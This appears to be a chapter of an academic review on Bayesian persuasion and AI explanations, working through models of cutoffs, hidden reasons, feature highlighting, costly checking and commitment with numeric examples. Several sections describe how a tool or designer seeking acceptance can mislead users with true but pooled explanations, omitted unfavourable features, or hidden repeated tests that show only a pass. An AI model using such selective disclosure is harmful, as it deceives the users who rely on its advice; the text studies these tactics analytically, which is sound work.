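The 50% cutoff beat the raw score by 4 percentage points and having no AI by 6. Its advantage over the raw score fell to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications each person got. The cutoff closed about a third of the gap between the raw score and always following the AI. The other two cutoffs did no better than having no AI, so the benefit came from where the cutoff was, not from simplicity itself.

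The specialists' stated beliefs suggest why. They mostly approved when they put the chance of repayment above 50%, which was sensible given what they believed. But they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application and too little to the AI's. With the 50% cutoff, they followed the AI more closely than with the raw score, but only when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%. They also decided about 7% faster with the cutoff.

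They were less good at choosing the display that helped them. At the end, 69 asked for the full score, 45 for a cutoff and 35 for no AI. Half of those who had earned the most with a cutoff still asked for the full score. No single cutoff suited everyone, either. A statistical model fitted to the results predicts that moving 45% of the specialists to a cutoff of 30% or 70% would add another 2.5 points on average, though Dreyfuss and Hoong had not yet tested this. Matching specialists to cutoffs would require personal data, and a designer paid for acceptance could use the same kind of data to set a separate cutoff for each user.

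The main weakness of the experiment is that the AI had every fact the specialists saw, and their own reading of those facts added nothing to its score. Anything that made them follow the AI more closely was therefore bound to make them more accurate, and a lender could have done even better by using the AI alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) make this point about the study in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In their own fact-checking experiment, where people did add useful information, the best policy for the cases left to people was to show them the AI's full estimate, although a three-level "stoplight" did about as well.

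Hiding differences can hurt even a perfectly rational user if she has knowledge of her own. Suppose the user with a threshold of 0.7 has her own check, which is right two thirds of the time. If she sees the exact confidence, she accepts from 0.54 upwards when her check is favourable and only from 0.82 when it is not, and she gains 0.055 per case. If she sees only two explanations that divide at 0.7, she accepts everything above the cutoff and rejects everything below it, whatever her check indicates. Her gain drops to 0.045, the same as if she had no check.

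### Hiding the reasons for a disagreement

The loan specialists saw scores without reasons. In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a designer withholds reasons that the AI could give. Hiding the reasons works by changing why the user thinks the AI disagrees with her. It cannot correct mistakes in her reasoning, because they assume she is rational.

In the model, a doctor examines two places in an image for an abnormality. An abnormality in the decisive place means disease, while one in the other place is irrelevant. The doctor doesn't know for sure which place is decisive. Her attention skill is the chance that she notices an abnormality that is there, and her comprehension skill is the chance that she correctly identifies the decisive place. The AI has both skills too, at different levels. Neither the doctor nor the AI ever detects an abnormality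 that isn't there.

Suppose the doctor concludes that there is no disease and the AI recommends the opposite. The AI may have spotted an abnormality that she missed in the place she considers decisive. Li and colleagues call this an attention difference, and it always persuades her. Alternatively, the AI may also have found nothing there and based its recommendation on the other place. This is a comprehension difference, and it persuades her only if she doubts her own judgement enough. Li and colleagues suggest that this distinction explains why Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) found radiologists relying on AI more for lung cancer, where the difficulty is spotting the nodule, than for breast imaging, where it is interpreting what everyone can see.

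When an AI gives only its recommendation, the user has to guess whether a disagreement comes from a difference in attention or in comprehension, and she averages over the two possibilities. If the attention differences are enough to persuade her on average, she can end up accepting the comprehension differences too. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect.

Their formulas allow a worked case. About a quarter of patients have the disease. The doctor picks the right place 82% of the time and the AI 77.5%, but the AI notices 92% of abnormalities and she notices 82%. She has found an abnormality only in the place she considers irrelevant, and the AI recommends a diagnosis of disease. In 200 disagreements of this kind:

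- 29 are attention differences. The AI is right in all of them.
- 171 are comprehension differences. The AI is right in 78 of them and wrong in 93.

If the AI gives its reasons, she accepts the 29 and rejects the 171, so she is right 29 + 93 = 122 times, or 61%. If it gives none, she knows only that the AI is right in 107 of the 200, or 53.5%. Both kinds of error are equally bad for her, so she accepts every time because the AI is right more than half the time. Withholding the reasons makes her accept almost seven times as often and lowers her accuracy from 61% to 53.5%.

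This is the prosecutor's method again, with attention differences taking the place of the guilty. Li and colleagues accept that hiding reasons generally reduces accuracy when accuracy is all that matters. This can happen even when the doctor and the AI agree. For example, both may conclude that there is no disease, although the AI has dismissed an abnormality in the place the doctor considers decisive. If she saw the abnormality, she would change her mind.

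The averaging effect is stronger for less attentive users, who have more reason to suspect that they have missed something. It also depends on people and AI systems being more likely to miss things that are there than to see things that aren't. If the reverse were true, hiding the reasons would make the AI less persuasive.

### When hiding reasons makes decisions better

Hiding differences can raise accuracy when a motive other than accuracy leads the user to make worse decisions. Li and colleagues' main example is reputation. Suppose a supervisor sees the AI's advice and how the doctor responds, and the doctor wants to look skilled. An excellent doctor rightly overrules the AI when they read the same image differently. A weaker doctor should defer to the AI, but deferring would reveal that she is weaker, so she overrules it too.

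If the AI gives no reasons, even the excellent doctor accepts its advice, because it may have detected something she missed. The weaker doctor can then accept the advice without embarrassment, which improves her decisions. The excellent doctor's decisions get worse, but Li and colleagues prove that average accuracy rises if excellent doctors are rare enough.

But this benefit depends on what the supervisor can see, and a hospital could change that while still showing the doctor the AI's reasons. Li and colleagues also consider a doctor who consults an AI in private and sees all its reasons, while the supervisor sees only her final decision. This also makes her more accurate than if the supervisor were watching, though they prove it only for the case where abnormalities are equally common in the two places. Private use seems to be the better remedy where possible.

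Hiding reasons can also give the user an incentive to investigate. A doctor who can see the AI's reasons may rely on them instead of ordering another test. Without them, another test is worth more to her. In an example from Li and colleagues, she investigates more often and becomes more accurate as a result. This happens only when the AI detects few abnormalities or none, and the test is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

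### A user with different aims

The designers discussed so far either shared the user's goal or wanted acceptance for its own sake. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies a designer who wants good decisions but disagrees with the user about which decisions are good. Its example is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of maltreatment. The highest scores automatically trigger an investigation, and a social worker decides the other cases.

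Suppose the agency wants an investigation whenever the chance of maltreatment is at least 40%, but the social worker, who finds investigations burdensome, wants one only when the chance is at least 60%. Xu calls the range between these thresholds the disagreement interval. Suppose also that 40% of reports are true, and that the social worker has her own evidence, which correctly indicates whether a report is true 80% of the time.

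Without any software, she investigates only when her evidence points to maltreatment, because the chance of maltreatment is then 73%, compared with 14% otherwise. The agency would make the same choices.

The most informative software available scores a third of reports at 80% and the rest at 20%. The agency investigates the high-scoring reports itself. The social worker never investigates the others, because even evidence that points to maltreatment raises her estimate only to 50%, though the agency would want her to investigate at that level. If the agency counts 0.6 for investigating a true report and −0.4 for investigating a false one, it gets 14.4 per 100 reports with no software and only 13.3 with this software.

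The agency does better if it mixes some of the high-scoring reports in with the low ones until a low score means a 27% chance of maltreatment. Evidence of maltreatment then raises the social worker's estimate to exactly 60%, and she investigates. The agency's total rises to 15.2. More generally, Xu proves that whenever the most informative algorithm is not the best, the best one is usually as informative as possible in one direction and less informative in the other. She concludes that a rule requiring the most accurate predictions could make some decisions worse.

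This is a weaker defence of pooling than Dreyfuss and Hoong's, because the user does not gain. A threshold of 60% implies that the social worker counts 0.4 for a true report and −0.6 for a false one, so her total falls from 6.7 with the most informative software to 4.8 with the blurred version. The children may be better off, if the agency's threshold is the right one. But a vendor paid for acceptance could also argue that its users are too cautious. Xu leaves open whether users would detect such an algorithm and stop trusting it.

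### Helpful and self-serving cutoffs

In the earlier example, every level of the tool's confidence is equally common. A rational user with a threshold of 0.7 and no evidence of her own loses nothing if the cutoff is also 0.7, since she accepts the same cases as she would with exact numbers. If the cutoff is 0.4, which is best for a designer rewarded for acceptance, she loses everything she would have gained from exact numbers. The two designs look the same on the screen, with a strong explanation for some cases and a weak one for the others.

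The two cutoffs move closer together if the user discounts the tool's reports. In the table, "weight on the score" is how far her belief moves from 50%, as a share of how far it should move. The helpful designer maximizes the user's gain, and the self-serving designer maximizes acceptance.

| Weight on the score | Helpful cutoff | Self-serving cutoff | Gain, exact score | Gain, helpful cutoff | Gain, self-serving cutoff |
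|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

If the user gives the score less than two thirds of the weight it deserves, she is better off with a designer who only wants acceptance than with the exact numbers. If she gives it less than about 57% of that weight, this designer chooses the same cutoff as one who wants to help her, because she is so hard to persuade that including any advice she should reject would lose her acceptance.

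Pooling cases to win acceptance can help users if they are too sceptical, as the loan specialists were. It can hurt users who trust the tool too much. Suppose a user accepts any group of cases with an average confidence of at least 0.66, although her true threshold is 0.7. The self-serving cutoff drops to 0.32, and she loses 0.027 per case, so she would do better to ignore the tool.

A user who keeps records can eventually tell a cutoff of 0.7 from one of 0.4, because recommendations with the strong explanation are right 85% of the time at 0.7 and 70% at 0.4. Over 100 such recommendations, that difference is about three times the variation she should expect from chance. But she has to find out which recommendations were right, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a customer repays. She will notice sooner that the strong explanation appears in 60% of cases instead of 30%, but a more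 accurate tool with an honest cutoff could produce the same figure.

The designer could also state the cutoff, as the messages in the loan experiment did. A rational user would still accept at a cutoff of 0.4, but she would know to look for a better tool.

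## The case that explanations tell a rational user nothing new

In the examples so far, the user learns the tool's confidence only through its explanations. Many real users can also examine the case themselves. A radiologist can look at the X-ray the tool analyzed, and a loan officer can read the application. Guo and colleagues argue that explanations are worthless to a rational user who has all the information the model had.

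### The garbling argument

Here *x* stands for the features of a case, *ŷ* for the model's prediction, *z* for the explanation and *s* for the truth that the user wants to know. Most explanation methods compute *z* from *x* and *ŷ*. The popular methods LIME and SHAP score how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Others pick out similar past cases.

Suppose the user sees *x* and *ŷ* and knows how they relate to the truth. She could then work out *z* herself, so seeing it cannot change her belief:

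P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ).

If her beliefs stay the same, so do her decisions. Writing R for the average payoff of a rational user with the information in brackets,

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ).

Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem of David Blackwell's. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the truth, the original signal is at least as useful for every decision. Anyone can get (*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) from (*x*, *ŷ*) by computing *z*, and can recover (*x*, *ŷ*) by dropping *z*, so the two are equally useful. This still holds if the explanation includes random noise, as long as the noise is unrelated to the truth.

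The same reasoning applies to the prediction, because the model computes *ŷ* from *x*. If the user has all of the model's inputs, then R(x, ŷ) = R(x), so the prediction doesn't help her either. The result is therefore correct, but it describes a user who has no use for the AI.

### Three measures of an explanation's value

Guo and colleagues define three values to measure how much an explanation could help a real person and how much it actually does. Each value is the difference between two average payoffs.

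| Value | Payoff of | Minus payoff of |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | A rational user who has the features | A rational user who knows only the base rates |
| Potential complementary | A rational user who has the features | A rational user who has only the decisions people make without the explanation |
| Behavioural | Real people who get the explanation | Real people who don't |

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation. It measures how much anyone could gain by telling cases apart, so if it is small, no explanation can help much. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.7 and all levels of confidence equally common, it is 0.045 per case if the features reveal only the confidence. The potential complementary value is the theoretic value minus what people already achieve without help. Only the behavioural value requires an experiment with the explanation itself.

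Guo and colleagues also split the theoretic value into what a rational user could get from the explanation alone, R(z) − R(∅), and the rest, which she can get only from the features. For a tool that predicts heart problems from chest X-rays, the theoretic value was about 0.12, a quarter of the payoff from base rates alone. Each of the four kinds of explanation they tried provided much less than that on its own.

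This split can expose pooling. In the earlier example, a strong explanation for every case above 0.7 is worth the full 0.045 by itself, while one for every case above 0.4 is worth zero. An auditor with a log of explanations and outcomes could estimate this value without knowing what the designer intended. But a low value wouldn't prove that the designer was seeking acceptance, since the X-ray explanations also scored low and nobody had designed them for that purpose.

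Guo and colleagues reanalysed two older experiments, and the measures helped explain the results. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained little information that people had not already used in their own judgements, and accuracy hardly changed. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did badly without explanations. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so a large part of the benefit probably came from something other than the information in the highlights.

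### Users who depend on the explanation

Jessica Hullman writes in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about her work with Guo and Ustun, that explanations can help imperfect users in two ways. They can give information about the truth directly, for example by stating the probability that the prediction is right. Or they can help the user get more out of the features, for example by letting her compare the model's reasons with her own understanding of the problem. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave measures of uncertainty out of explainable AI.

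Guo and colleagues describe three imperfect users. The first reads the features inaccurately, and an explanation may be easier for her to use than the raw data. The second has the right beliefs but makes mistakes when acting on them. If the highlighted features match the ones she expects, she can take this as a sign that the prediction is sound. The third does not know how the features or the predictions relate to the truth. She cannot judge the explanation any better than the prediction, so she benefits only if the explanation contains direct information, such as the probability that the AI is right.

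The user in the pooling argument is much like this third user. She knows how often each explanation turns out to be right, but she relies on the designer for any information about the case at hand. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) points out that the most commonly studied persuasion model also treats the sender as the receiver's only source of information, an assumption that many applications violate.

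So the garbling result and the pooling result hold for different users. Pooling works on a user who cannot see the model's inputs or cannot work out what they imply, as long as nobody shows her the system's exact confidence, but it fails on a user who can work out that confidence herself. Most users are probably somewhere in between.

### True explanations that pool cases

Suppose a tool recommends loans for approval. In every case it recommends, the applicant's income (A) and repayment history (B) support approval. Her time in her current job (C) also supports approval in half of these cases, and the tool's confidence in those is 0.9. In the other half, C counts against approval, and the tool's confidence is 0.5. The tool's explanation is always that the applicant has a good income and has repaid her past loans.

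The explanation is true every time, and both facts it cites did raise the model's score. But a loan officer who sees only the explanation can't tell the doubtful cases from the clear ones, so she believes the advice has a 0.7 chance of being right. If that is the minimum chance she requires to approve a loan, she approves them all.

| Per 100 cases | Explanation cites A and B | Explanation also cites C |
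|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100 | 50 |
| Approved and repaid | 70 | 45 |
| Approved and defaulted | 30 | 5 |
| Officer's total gain | 0 | 10 |

If she looks up C herself in one case out of five, chosen at random, she turns down half of those cases. Approvals fall to 90 and her gain rises to 2. In general, if she looks up C in a share *r* of cases, the designer keeps a share 1 − *r* of the extra approvals that pooling brings, so pooling helps the designer only to the extent that she relies on the explanation.

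A designer could produce this explanation without meaning to pool anything. Suppose the model starts from odds of 3 to 16 that an applicant will repay. A and B each multiply the odds by 4, which brings them to 3 to 1. C then multiplies or divides them by 3, giving 9 to 1 (a confidence of 0.9) or 1 to 1 (0.5). C has the smallest effect of the three, so a tool that lists the two most important factors will always leave it out, even though only C separates the good recommendations from the doubtful ones.

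Forbidding false statements would not help, since the tool makes none. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) studies when senders under such a rule do as well as a sender who can commit to any policy. These senders include politicians who choose which promises they can credibly make.

### Choosing which features to highlight

The loan tool shows two features out of three. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* models this kind of choice, with a designer who wants a person to decide well. An algorithm has access to all the features of a case and reveals the true values of at most *k* of them to this person, who has no time to inspect the rest. She knows how common each combination of features is, estimates what she hasn't seen, and decides.

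The results depend on how the user interprets the algorithm's selection of features. A sophisticated user considers why the algorithm chose these features and not others, while a naive user accepts the values she sees and infers the others as if the algorithm had chosen at random.

In the loan example, sophisticated and naive officers react the same way to a tool that always cites A and B, because a choice that never varies contains no information. If the tool also cites C whenever C is favourable, a sophisticated officer who doesn't see C infers that it is unfavourable and puts the chance of repayment at 0.5. A naive officer assumes that C is as likely to be favourable as unfavourable and keeps the estimate at 0.7.

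Naive users let a designer go beyond the limits of Bayesian persuasion. Suppose half the officers have a threshold of 0.7 and half have 0.85. If they are naive, they all approve when the tool cites C, and the less cautious half also approve when it doesn't, so the approval rate is 75%. No policy can get more than 57% from sophisticated officers. The naive officers' average belief is 0.8, although the advice is right only 70% of the time. A user who reasons correctly could never be that far off on average. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting* acknowledges that a designer whose aims differ from the user's could deceive her by leaving out the most relevant features, even though every value shown is correct.

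The paper's main results are about a helpful designer, who can still do harm by misjudging the user. In one example, the first of two numbers is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm can show the user only one of the numbers, and she has to guess both. If it shows the first when their sum is odd and the second when the sum is even, a sophisticated user always gets both right. When she sees that the first number is 1, she knows the sum is odd, so the second must be 0. A naive user who sees the first number guesses 4.5 for the second. Her squared error averages 10.25 over the four combinations, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed her the second number. A policy meant for naive users can also be far from the best for sophisticated users.

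Finding the best policy for sophisticated users is NP-hard, even if every feature is a yes or a no and the algorithm may show only one, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. For naive users, a computer can try every set of up to *k* features, as long as *k* is small. If the features are independent yes-or-no facts and the user has to estimate them all, the best choice is to show her the ones that differ most from their averages. Among the loans that the tool recommends, A and B are always favourable, so they are never surprising. A rule that selected the most surprising features within that group would cite C first.

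Showing a naive user more can also make her estimates worse. Suppose two features are never both present, and the other three combinations are equally likely. In a case where neither is present, a user who sees nothing gives each feature a 1/3 chance of being present, for a total squared error of 2/9. If she learns that the first is absent, she raises her estimate for the second to 1/2, and her total error grows to 1/4.

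The same thing happened in a simulation with data on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area. A simulated naive user estimated each home's value and other characteristics more accurately from ten features picked for that home than from all 43 features other than the price. This worked because the algorithm knew the true answers and picked the features that would move her estimates closest to them. A designer paid to win acceptance could use the same method to pick the features that bring her closest to accepting.

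### Users who can check for themselves

The loan officer could also look up C, or investigate the applicant further. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) notes that analyses of persuasion typically assume that the receiver does no fact-checking. But pooling gives the loan officer a strong reason to check.

Suppose the average confidence behind an explanation is *m*, and a check would settle whether the advice is right. A user who checks accepts only right advice and gets *m*(1 − *t*) on average. If *m* is at least *t*, she would otherwise accept everything and get *m* − *t*, so the check is worth

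m(1 − t) − (m − t) = t(1 − m).

If *m* is below *t*, she would otherwise reject, and the check is worth *m*(1 − *t*). Both expressions are largest when *m* = *t*, which is where a designer who pools to the limit leaves her. With a threshold of 0.7, the check is then worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is large compared with the 0.3 she gains from accepting a right recommendation. In the earlier example with equally common levels of confidence, a check on the cases she accepts under full disclosure is worth half as much, 0.105 on average.

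A partial check can also be worth making. Nobody can find out in advance whether an applicant will repay, but looking up C saves the officer a loss of 0.2 in half the cases, so it is worth 0.1.

The designer should anticipate this. Suppose a coding tool has the same two levels of confidence, 0.9 and 0.5, equally common. The user can find out for certain whether a change works by testing it, at a cost of 0.175. If every change comes with the same explanation, she tests them all and accepts the 70% that work. The designer can do better with two explanations:

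- A strong explanation for 70% of the changes, of which 75% work. Testing one is worth 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, no more than it costs, so she accepts without testing.
- A moderate explanation for the other 30%, of which 58% work. She would reject these outright if she couldn't test them. Testing is just worth its cost, so she tests them and accepts the ones that work.

Acceptance is 87.5%. Testing loses the designer acceptances where the user would have said yes without it, but gains others where she would have said no. If the cost of a test falls to 0.14, the strong explanation has to be right 80% of the time to stop her from testing, and acceptance falls to 83%. The user's gain doubles, from 0.035 to 0.07 per change.

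Lily Ling Yang (2024), in *Information Design with Costly State Verification*, finds a similar pattern when checks are costly and sometimes fail. The best policy needs at most three messages, each recommending an action and whether to verify.

Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, let the receiver buy any amount of extra information. The sender then has an optimal policy under which she buys none, because he can tell her in advance whatever she would have found out. (This need not hold when the check is all or nothing, like the test of the code change.) Her ability to check still hurts the sender. It helps the receiver when there are two states and two actions, as in accepting or rejecting advice. When she has more options, it can hurt her, because the sender may withhold more to keep her from learning things that would lead her to an action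 he wants to prevent.

In these models, each check is a response to a particular message. An organisation might instead fix in advance how often it will check. *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification* (Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh, 2026) has a model closer to this. There too, the sender can reduce checking by providing more information, but loses some of the benefit of persuasion.

However, making checking easier doesn't always make messages more informative. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026), a sender commits to a policy and wants as many people as possible to accept. He bears a cost that rises the further his messages spread people's beliefs. Fewer than half of the proposals are good. After seeing the message, each person can learn the truth for certain at a private cost, which is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum.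 In the simplest version, everyone has a threshold of 0.5.

If the sender can inform people with little or no effort, making it easier for them to check makes the sender's best message more informative or leaves it unchanged, and the sender is worse off. In the courtroom example, suppose a wrong verdict lowers the judge's utility by 1 and learning the truth lowers it by at most 0.5. She would then check every "guilty" result if such results were right only half the time. By Lukyanov and Safaryan's formulas, the prosecutor should make "guilty" results right 71% of the time, and he gets convictions in 35% of cases instead of 60%.

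If informing people is expensive, cheaper checks can make the sender's best message less informative, because the sender saves money by saying less and letting people discover the good cases for themselves. Everyone can end up worse off. For example, if 30% of proposals are good and the highest cost of a check falls from 0.67 to 0.5, the sender stops providing any information for some costs of informing. People then check 60% of the time instead of 45%, but their average loss, counting both mistakes and the cost of checking, rises from 0.19 to 0.21.

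An AI tool that already computes its confidence can show it at almost no cost, so making its advice easier to check should usually lead the designer to give more informative explanations. Easier checking could instead lead to less informative explanations if the designer had to pay for studies to learn how reliable the tool is on different kinds of case.

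## What the designer must be able to commit to

In the running example, every level of confidence is equally common and the user's threshold is 0.7. A designer who has promised a cutoff of 0.4 has a reason to break that promise in 40 of every 100 cases. The policy requires a weak explanation in these cases, and the user rejects them. If she believes the promise, she would accept each of them when shown the strong explanation instead.

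She knows this too, so she won't believe the promise unless something holds the designer to it. If nothing does, the designer shows the strong explanation every time. The average confidence behind it is then 0.5, which is below her threshold, so her acceptance rate falls from 60% to zero.

A more elaborate set of explanations would not help. The designer would always pick the explanation most likely to win acceptance, so all the explanations in use must be equally likely to win it. If that likelihood were above zero, the average confidence behind each explanation would have to be at least 0.7. The average over all cases is only 0.5, so the likelihood must be zero.

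Honest designers have the same problem. A designer who promised to use the strong explanation only above 0.7 would be tempted to break the promise in 70 cases out of 100, so the user would again accept nothing. The user would then lose the 0.045 per case that an honest explanation is worth to her.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit does at least as well as in any other communication game with the same receiver. The 60% is therefore the most a designer can achieve with rational users, and a designer with less power to commit achieves between zero and 60%.

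### Settings where commitment is plausible

Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that the assumption is strong, but argue that it is weaker than it looks. They show that a sender using the best policy never wants to keep investigating, even after a disappointing result. In the courtroom example, the judge already convicts when the result is "guilty", so more evidence could only make conviction less likely. A defendant with the result "innocent" is certainly innocent, so more evidence wouldn't lead to a conviction.

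Another worry is that the sender will hide the result. "Bayesian Persuasion" shows that this makes no difference as long as the receiver knows which investigation the sender chose and the sender cannot forge the outcome. A judge who knows that a test took place but doesn't hear the result can assume it was the worst possible one for the sender.

They list five kinds of setting in which they find the assumption reasonable:

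- The law may require disclosure. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the accused. They would volunteer the rest anyway.
- A sender who can't avoid having the information may be able to fix a rule for releasing it. Examples are a school that gives coarse grades and an agency that scores hospitals.
- Organisations follow set procedures for things like tenure reviews, because of contracts or their reputation.
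- Outsiders may be able to see that a study is under way and check its results later. Major medical journals only consider randomised trials that were registered before the first patient enrolled.
- The receiver may watch the whole thing herself, as with a public taste test or a trial version of a piece of software.

An AI explanation policy is most like the hospital scores, since the designer already has the AI's confidence level and fixes a rule for showing it. Kamenica and Gentzkow don't explain what would keep the agency to its rule. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, use very similar examples to make the opposite point. Schools have a reason to inflate grades, and credit rating agencies to give better ratings in exchange for future business. Outsiders often cannot check whether either follows its stated policy.

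### When users see only how often each explanation appears

Outsiders can often count how many times a sender uses each message, though. Many universities publish their grade distributions, and anyone can tally an agency's ratings. Lin and Liu therefore study a sender who can break his own rule in any way that leaves these totals unchanged. They call a policy credible if no such change would benefit him, given how the receiver responds to each message.

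In the running example, users expect the strong explanation in 60% of cases. The designer could secretly swap cases, showing the strong explanation at a confidence of 0.2 and the weak one at 0.9, but would gain nothing because users would accept 60% of cases either way. Lin and Liu prove that every policy is credible if the sender cares only about what the receiver does. If the designer showed the strong explanation more often than promised, users could respond by treating it as meaningless.

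However, such a designer has no reason to keep to the policy either. Giving the strong explanation to a random 60% of cases would earn the designer just as much, so even a slight preference about which cases users accept determines whether the designer keeps to the policy. Lin and Liu show this with two examples that use the courtroom numbers.

A dealer has 100 used cars, 30 good and 70 bad, and a buyer will take a car if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The dealer's best policy is to pass all 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones. A sale is worth 2 to the dealer, an unsold good car 1, and an unsold bad car 0. The dealer would therefore rather pass 60 bad cars and keep all the good ones, and the buyer would see the same 60 passes and 40 fails.

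A school has 100 students, 30 strong and 70 weak, and employers will hire a student who is at least 50% likely to be strong. Placing a strong student is worth 2 to the school and placing a weak one is worth 1, so the school would only lose by replacing strong students with weak ones.

| Sender's total payoff | Keeps to the policy | Makes the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Used-car dealer | 120 | 150 |
| School | 90 | 60 |

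The school can therefore do as well as if it were fully committed, but the dealer cannot sell any cars. If any label led to a sale, the dealer would swap good cars carrying that label for bad cars carrying another, and the buyer would expect this. The dealer ends up with 30, the value of the unsold good cars.

Lin and Liu prove that the dealer's problem is general. If higher quality makes the receiver want to accept more but makes the sender want acceptance less, the sender cannot credibly convey any useful information. If higher quality makes both want acceptance more and the receiver has only two options, the sender loses nothing by having to be credible.

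An AI vendor could be in either position. If it also sells a service for fixing mistakes, and so earns slightly more when users accept wrong advice, it would show the strong explanation in the 60% of cases with the lowest confidence. Those cases have an average confidence of 0.3, and a user who foresaw this would accept nothing.

If the vendor instead pays a regulator a tenth of its fee for each wrong recommendation a user accepts, it prefers users to accept the better cases, which makes the cutoff policy credible. But an accepted case with a 0.4 chance of being right still earns the vendor 94% of the fee on average, so a penalty this small leaves the cutoff at 0.4 and users still gain nothing.

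The penalty would rule out one of the stranger policies, though. When half the users have a threshold of 0.6 and half have 0.8, the designer's best policy gives cases between 0.40 and 0.45 a stronger explanation than cases between 0.45 and 0.75. A vendor with even a slight preference for good cases would secretly swap the two groups' explanations. Only policies that give better cases stronger explanations would be credible, and acceptance would fall from 45% to 40%.

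The totals are also less reliable when there are few cases. Lin and Liu show that when a sender has a fixed quota for each message and a limited number of cases to label, the results for a large population hold approximately if the sample is big enough. In the running example, suppose the designer labels cases in batches of ten and gives the strong explanation to the best six. Some batches contain few good cases, so the chosen cases have an average confidence of 0.68 and the user rejects them all. The designer has to lower the quota to five. With batches of 100, the quota can be 59, almost the full 60%.

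*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* offers one reason a designer would keep the totals fixed, based on repeated dealings. If each case is an independent draw from the same distribution, the sender can get away with exactly those deviations that preserve the frequency of each message. Lin and Liu's one-off model then describes the long-run result.

### True claims that leave things out

Users might be able to check individual claims instead of watching the totals. Suppose the designer's claims about the system's confidence can be vague but must be true. If the confidence is 0.83, the designer may say "at least 0.4" or "between 0.8 and 0.9", but not "at least 0.9".

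Economists long expected such a rule to bring out the whole truth, through a process called unravelling. Suppose a customer buys more of a product the better she thinks it is. The seller with the best product will prove its quality so that she doesn't mistake it for a worse one. The second-best seller is then the best of those still silent, so it proves its product's quality too, and so on down to the worst. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* credits this result to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom.

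The argument holds only if the buyer responds to every small improvement, and a user who only accepts or rejects does not. If she accepts whenever she hears "at least 0.4", the designer gains nothing by proving that a case is at 0.95, so the clear cases can stay pooled with the borderline ones.

The policy with a cutoff of 0.4 then needs no promise:

1. When confidence is at least 0.4, the designer says so. The user knows that such cases average 0.7, and she accepts.
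2. When confidence is below 0.4, the designer cannot say this, because it would be false.
3. If the designer tries some other vague claim, such as "between 0.1 and 0.9", the user assumes that the confidence is at the low end and rejects.

*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* proves that a sender who can make only true claims has an equilibrium as good for him as full commitment if the receiver has two actions and the state can take any value in a continuous range. With more than two actions, the result also requires a best policy that uses no randomization and leaves the sender at least as well off in every case as revealing the truth would.

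The strange policy for users with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 passes this test, because in every case it persuades at least as many users as reporting the exact confidence would. But the designer would have to tell users that the confidence was "either between 0.40 and 0.45 or at least 0.75". Although this would be true, users would have good reason to ask why the designer put it that way.

The same rules also allow an equilibrium that is better for users. If the user assumes the lowest confidence that each vague claim allows, she treats "at least 0.4" as 0.4 and rejects. The designer then has to state the confidence precisely in the clear cases to get them accepted. Acceptance is 30%, and the user gains 0.045 per case instead of nothing. A rule against false statements does not determine which of these outcomes occurs, because that depends on how users interpret vague claims.

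The same goes for the loan tool that never mentions time in the current job. It can leave this out as long as officers don't find the omission odd, but if they take the omission as bad news, the tool has to mention time in the job whenever it is favourable.

Unravelling can return when users have many different thresholds. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, any small increase in perceived confidence wins over a few more users, so the designer wants to prove how good each case is, starting with the best. A designer limited to true claims therefore has to reveal everything, even though a committed designer would be indifferent between all explanation policies here.

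True claims also help the designer less when there are only a few levels of confidence. The prosecutor's best policy returns "guilty" for 3/7 of innocent defendants. If he already knows who is innocent and chooses what to say case by case, he will use the convincing message for all of them, and the judge will stop believing it. He then convicts only the 30% of defendants whose guilt he can prove. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* shows that this loss disappears as the levels become more numerous and each becomes rarer. It also disappears if the true statements available to him are determined by chance, because this supplies the randomness that his policy needs.

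### Hidden tests

In the examples so far, the user knows how much the designer knows. But a designer might run several checks on a recommendation and show only the one that came out well. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) split the usual commitment assumption into three parts: the receiver sees which tests the sender runs, the sender discloses every result, and the sender can't fake results. They keep only the last part and find that the sender can often do as well as under full commitment.

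One of their examples translates easily to a coding tool. Half of all changes work, and the user accepts a change if it is at least 75% likely to work. With full commitment, the tool can get two thirds of changes accepted. Now suppose the tool tests changes in private, and the user doesn't know how many tests it ran. It can always run at least one, and after each test there is a 50% chance that it can run another.

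The tool uses a test that every working change passes and that a broken change passes one time in five. It repeats this test as often as it can and shows a pass if it gets one. Taken at face value, a pass would mean the change is 83% likely to work. But with repeats, a broken change gets at least one pass a third of the time, so the user lowers her estimate to exactly 75%. She still accepts, and the overall acceptance rate remains two thirds because the designer has made up for the user's suspicion by choosing a stricter test.

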